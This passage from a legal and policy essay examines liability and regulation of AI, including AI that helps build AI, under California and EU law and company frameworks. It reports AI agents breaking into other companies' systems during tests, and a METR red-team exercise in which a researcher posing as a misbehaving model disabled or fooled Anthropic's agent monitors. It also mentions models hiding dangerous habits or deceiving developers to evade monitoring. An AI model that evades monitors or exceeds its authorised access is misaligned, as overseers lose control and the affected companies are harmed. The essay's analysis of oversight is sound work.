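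Copyright registration handles the problem better than the patent system in one respect. Applicants must disclaim AI-generated material if it makes up more than a trivial part of the work, but a brief statement is enough, and they keep the rights to their own contribution. The 2025 patent guidance requires no such statement. The disclaimer makes it easier for someone who wrote half of a program to be honest about the rest, but it does little for a company whose engineers only described what they wanted and approved the result.

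## What statutes and regulators require of developers

Most rules on AI safety and compensation impose duties on whoever developed, changed, sold or used an AI system, whether or not the system meets the four conditions for a tool. Unlike patent and copyright law, they don't depend on how much of the work a person did. A few newer rules and company policies also treat AI that helps build AI as a separate risk.

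### California rules out one defence

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

The same section defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so the legislature accepted that AI can act with some independence and decided that this is no excuse. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which analyses an earlier draft of the bill, describes the principle as making people responsible for harm "regardless of the sophistication or autonomy of the tools they use". The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence, and its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot.

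The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the draft because they feared courts would refuse to hear any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies.

This means a company can still use part of the barred argument. Suppose a company's agent deletes ten years of family photographs while tidying a customer's files. The company can't defend itself by saying the agent chose to do it. But if the customer claims the company was careless, the company can still argue that no careful company would have expected the deletion, partly because the agent acts independently. That argument is harder to win because the company has to defend its own testing and warnings. The customer can also point to earlier cases of agents deleting files,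 and each new case makes the next one easier to foresee.

AB 316 probably has more effect on how courts divide the blame. In California, each defendant in an injury case pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the fault. If a jury awarded $100,000 for pain and suffering and could assign 40% of the fault to the AI system, the company would pay $60,000 and the victim would never get the rest. Under AB 316, a defendant can point to the fault of "any other person or entity". A company might argue that its AI system is an entity, but a court that agreed would defeat the purpose of the law.

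The law doesn't create new liability, since the injured person still has to prove every part of the claim. It also doesn't settle which company should pay. In the earlier example of a flaw that passed through three companies' models, each company could still blame the other two, though none could blame a model.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a revised Product Liability Directive, goes further because an injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. It will cover products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text, which a *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

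The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and a long list of warnings can't make an unsafe product safe. So a developer can owe compensation without deserving blame, which is the distinction Königs drew.

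Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, or lost data that they don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover his air fare, and Derek Mobley could not have used it to challenge his job rejections. Hugging Face couldn't use it either, because it is a company.

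A product's ability to keep learning after it is sold is one factor in deciding whether it is defective. According to the directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Matthias argued the opposite about his self-adjusting lift, though he was writing about blame. Under the directive, the lift's manufacturer should pay if the lift's unpredictable behaviour injures someone, because the manufacturer chose to design it that way.

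Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. AI developers will seldom be able to use this defence. It isn't available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, which a company that runs a model on its own servers can always do.

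A substantial modification creates a new product and restarts the ten-year period for bringing claims. Unless other safety rules set a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger. The change can come from an update or an AI system's continuous learning. Anyone else who makes such a change without the manufacturer's consent and then supplies the product becomes a manufacturer too. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that a substantial modification could bring an older product under the new rules.

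### How the directive would apply to a chain of models

Suppose the customer who mixed bleach and ammonia lives in the EU. Model A wrote a filter that removed safety warnings from model B's data, B graded model C's answers during training, and C gave the customer the advice. The company that sold C is its manufacturer, whether or not a person wrote the faulty filter.

If different companies made the three models, the customer might also want to claim against the makers of A and B. The directive covers makers of defective components, but only if the component is part of the product or connected to it. B helped train C but isn't inside it. The customer would probably have to claim from the company that sold C, which could then try to recover some of the money from the others under its contracts with them. This outcome matches the moral argument that C's seller was the most responsible, but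 it gives the makers of A and B less reason to be careful than makers of brakes or batteries have.

The seller of C might reply that its assistant only supplied information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar argument under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The argument seems weaker for an AI assistant, because the directive now treats software as a product, and under its recitals people can expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. But the courts have yet to decide how to distinguish a defective program from bad information.

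Under the rules of evidence, an injured customer doesn't have to reconstruct a long chain of models. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence in its possession. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume a defect. If technical complexity would still make proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without explaining how the AI system works internally.

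A company that kept few records to avoid disclosure would be taking a risk, because it would also have less evidence to rebut the presumption.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. This defence could matter a great deal for models that learn from other models.

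A student model might pick up a dangerous habit from its teacher through harmless-looking numbers and show it only in response to an unusual prompt. Its developer couldn't plead ignorance of subliminal learning, because researchers described it in 2025. The developer would have to prove that no known method could have revealed the habit, not just that finding it would have been expensive or difficult. The recitals also refer to knowledge during the whole period the manufacturer controls the product, so a defect that was undiscoverable at release might become discoverable as testing methods improve.

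Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

### How far countries have adopted the directive

EU directives take effect through national laws, and many countries will be late. By Reed Smith's count in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

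These delays matter to injured people because they generally can't enforce a directive directly against a company. In a country that hasn't passed a new law, courts should interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can, but some claims that would succeed in Hungary may fail.

### Who is the provider of a model

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt, and most of its duties for large models fall on the provider. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The definition doesn't require people to do any particular part of the development, so a company whose AI agents wrote all the training code would still be the provider.

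Many models reach the EU inside another company's product. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the original developer is still the provider unless it explicitly ruled out use in the EU. If it did, the company that built the model into its product becomes the provider.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models depend heavily on the amount of computation used in training. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk.

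The total includes computation used to generate synthetic data, which a recital of the Act lists alongside pretraining and fine-tuning. Engineers estimate that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and that generating text takes about two. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the higher threshold. If its developer used another model of the same size to write 8 trillion of those tokens, that would add about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, bringing the total to about 1.06 × 10²⁵ and putting the new model over the threshold.

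This is one of the few places where the law directly accounts for AI's role in making AI, but it measures only the amount of computation. An agent that found a much better training method could make a model more capable while reducing its total computation.

### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

Companies often adapt models that others made. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July, such a company becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The indicative test is whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines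 published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

Very few changes will reach that level. The agents on PostTrainBench had one processor for ten hours. Even at 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could use 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a nine-hundredth of the lower fallback figure. Yet they made small models much better at some tasks. Removing a model's safety training could take as little computation, so the test is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

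The Product Liability Directive's test is better for this purpose because it considers whether the change created or increased a danger. A company could therefore retrain someone else's model cheaply, make it more dangerous, and be liable as its manufacturer without becoming its provider under the AI Act. The Commission set the AI Act's threshold high to avoid burdening every business that fine-tunes a model. That is sensible for most of them, but it leaves some risky modifications to other rules.

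The one-third test doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the provider later builds from the same large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. This now matters in a dispute about models that no customer has ever used.

### Testing and internal use before release

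Soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 31 July). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained to The Next Web about the Hugging Face break-in that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

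The AI Act may not cover such tests. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. A recital also suggests that the rules shouldn't apply to a model that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the research exemption means the law doesn't cover the tests.

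One reply to those lawyers is that the provider of a model with systemic risk must deal with risks from its *development* as well as its use. Another relies on the lifecycle rule. If an experimental agent came from the same pretraining run as a model already on sale, it belongs to that model's lifecycle, and the provider's duties arguably extend to it. This second reply doesn't cover an agent built on an entirely new model.

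The other reply concerns unreleased models that companies use internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. If a model writes much of the code and data for a product that customers buy, its work may well be essential to providing that product. On this reading, the more a company relies on AI to build AI, the harder it is to call the work purely internal. But the recital was probably written with more ordinary internal software in mind. Recitals can also guide how courts interpret a law, but they are not binding.

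The European Commission's view may soon become clearer. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Since August, Commission officials have been able to demand technical records, examine how models work and question company staff, as JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) explains. They can also fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

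People harmed by a test would struggle to claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. They would usually have to prove fault under national law instead. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Benifei discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring liability rules back.

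California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models that took effect in January 2026, avoids part of this problem by expressly covering a developer's internal use of its models.

### Rules for AI that helps to build AI

Laws and company policies treat automated AI research quite differently. This table uses 2025 versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

| Rule or policy | What it covers | What follows | Who judges |
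|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A model's ability to automate AI research, as a possible source of systemic risk | The company must assess the risk and keep it acceptable | The company, supervised by the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk from the largest models, including their internal use | The company publishes a safety framework, follows it and reports to the state | The company, but the attorney general can sue |
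| OpenAI, "High" level | A model that helps every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Stronger security | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind | AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could replace any Google team working on better AI | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use | Google DeepMind |
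| Anthropic | AI that could replace all its research staff, or an observed or expected doubling of progress due largely to AI | No automatic pause | Anthropic, with some outside review |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has no fixed threshold for automated research, so each company sets its own levels of acceptable risk. Every company that signs the code's safety chapter must assess the risk of people losing control of a model.

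SB 53 has no threshold for automated research either. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count. A break-in that only exposed data might not have to be reported. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, which is small for companies of this size.

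The companies' own thresholds are more specific but far apart. In Cotra's simplified model of AI progress, doubling the pace, which is Anthropic's threshold, takes about nine times as much research labour as before. Reaching five times the pace, the level at which OpenAI promised to stop, would require algorithms to improve nine times as fast, which would take 81 times the labour. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far below OpenAI's.

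Anthropic relied on expected progress when it announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold. Counting expected progress is sensible, since a company that waits until it has measured a doubling may have little time left to prepare. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, especially if the evidence is confidential.

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. In February, it had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, a decision the Center for AI Safety criticised in its November statement against the company. Outsiders mainly get a published argument about the risk instead, and that argument may be weak. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic planned changes in response,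 and METR published a second version of its review to cover them. The review seems to have improved the report, but Anthropic still decided what to do about the risk.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an early case, in which a METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes. The test suggests that the monitors are easy to defeat for someone who can plan in private, but that current models would find it very hard because they do much of their planning in text the monitors can read. An evaluator who saw only the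 finished model would probably not have found this out.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) reserves OpenAI's right to redact confidential information and ask for delays.

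Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners who work inside a bank. METR may have similar access, but it can only publish its findings, while bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it does. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but The Next Web reported in July that the office had struggled to get access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Regulators could combine access with legal power by requiring companies to admit evaluators and requiring those evaluators to report serious problems to the authorities.

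### State laws that deny AI legal personhood

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah passed a law in 2024 that stops its government and courts from recognising AI, bodies of water, plants or the weather as persons.

These lists show that the legislators were concerned with more than AI. Campaigners elsewhere had won legal rights for rivers, and a river can be a legal person without anyone believing that it makes decisions. The bans therefore don't depend on any view of what AI can do, and would apply equally to an AI system that ran a whole research programme by itself.

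The bans also do little to determine who pays for harm. They prevent an AI system from being a defendant, which removes one way for a company to shift the blame, but they don't make the company liable instead. AB 316 addresses that problem more directly, without mentioning personhood.
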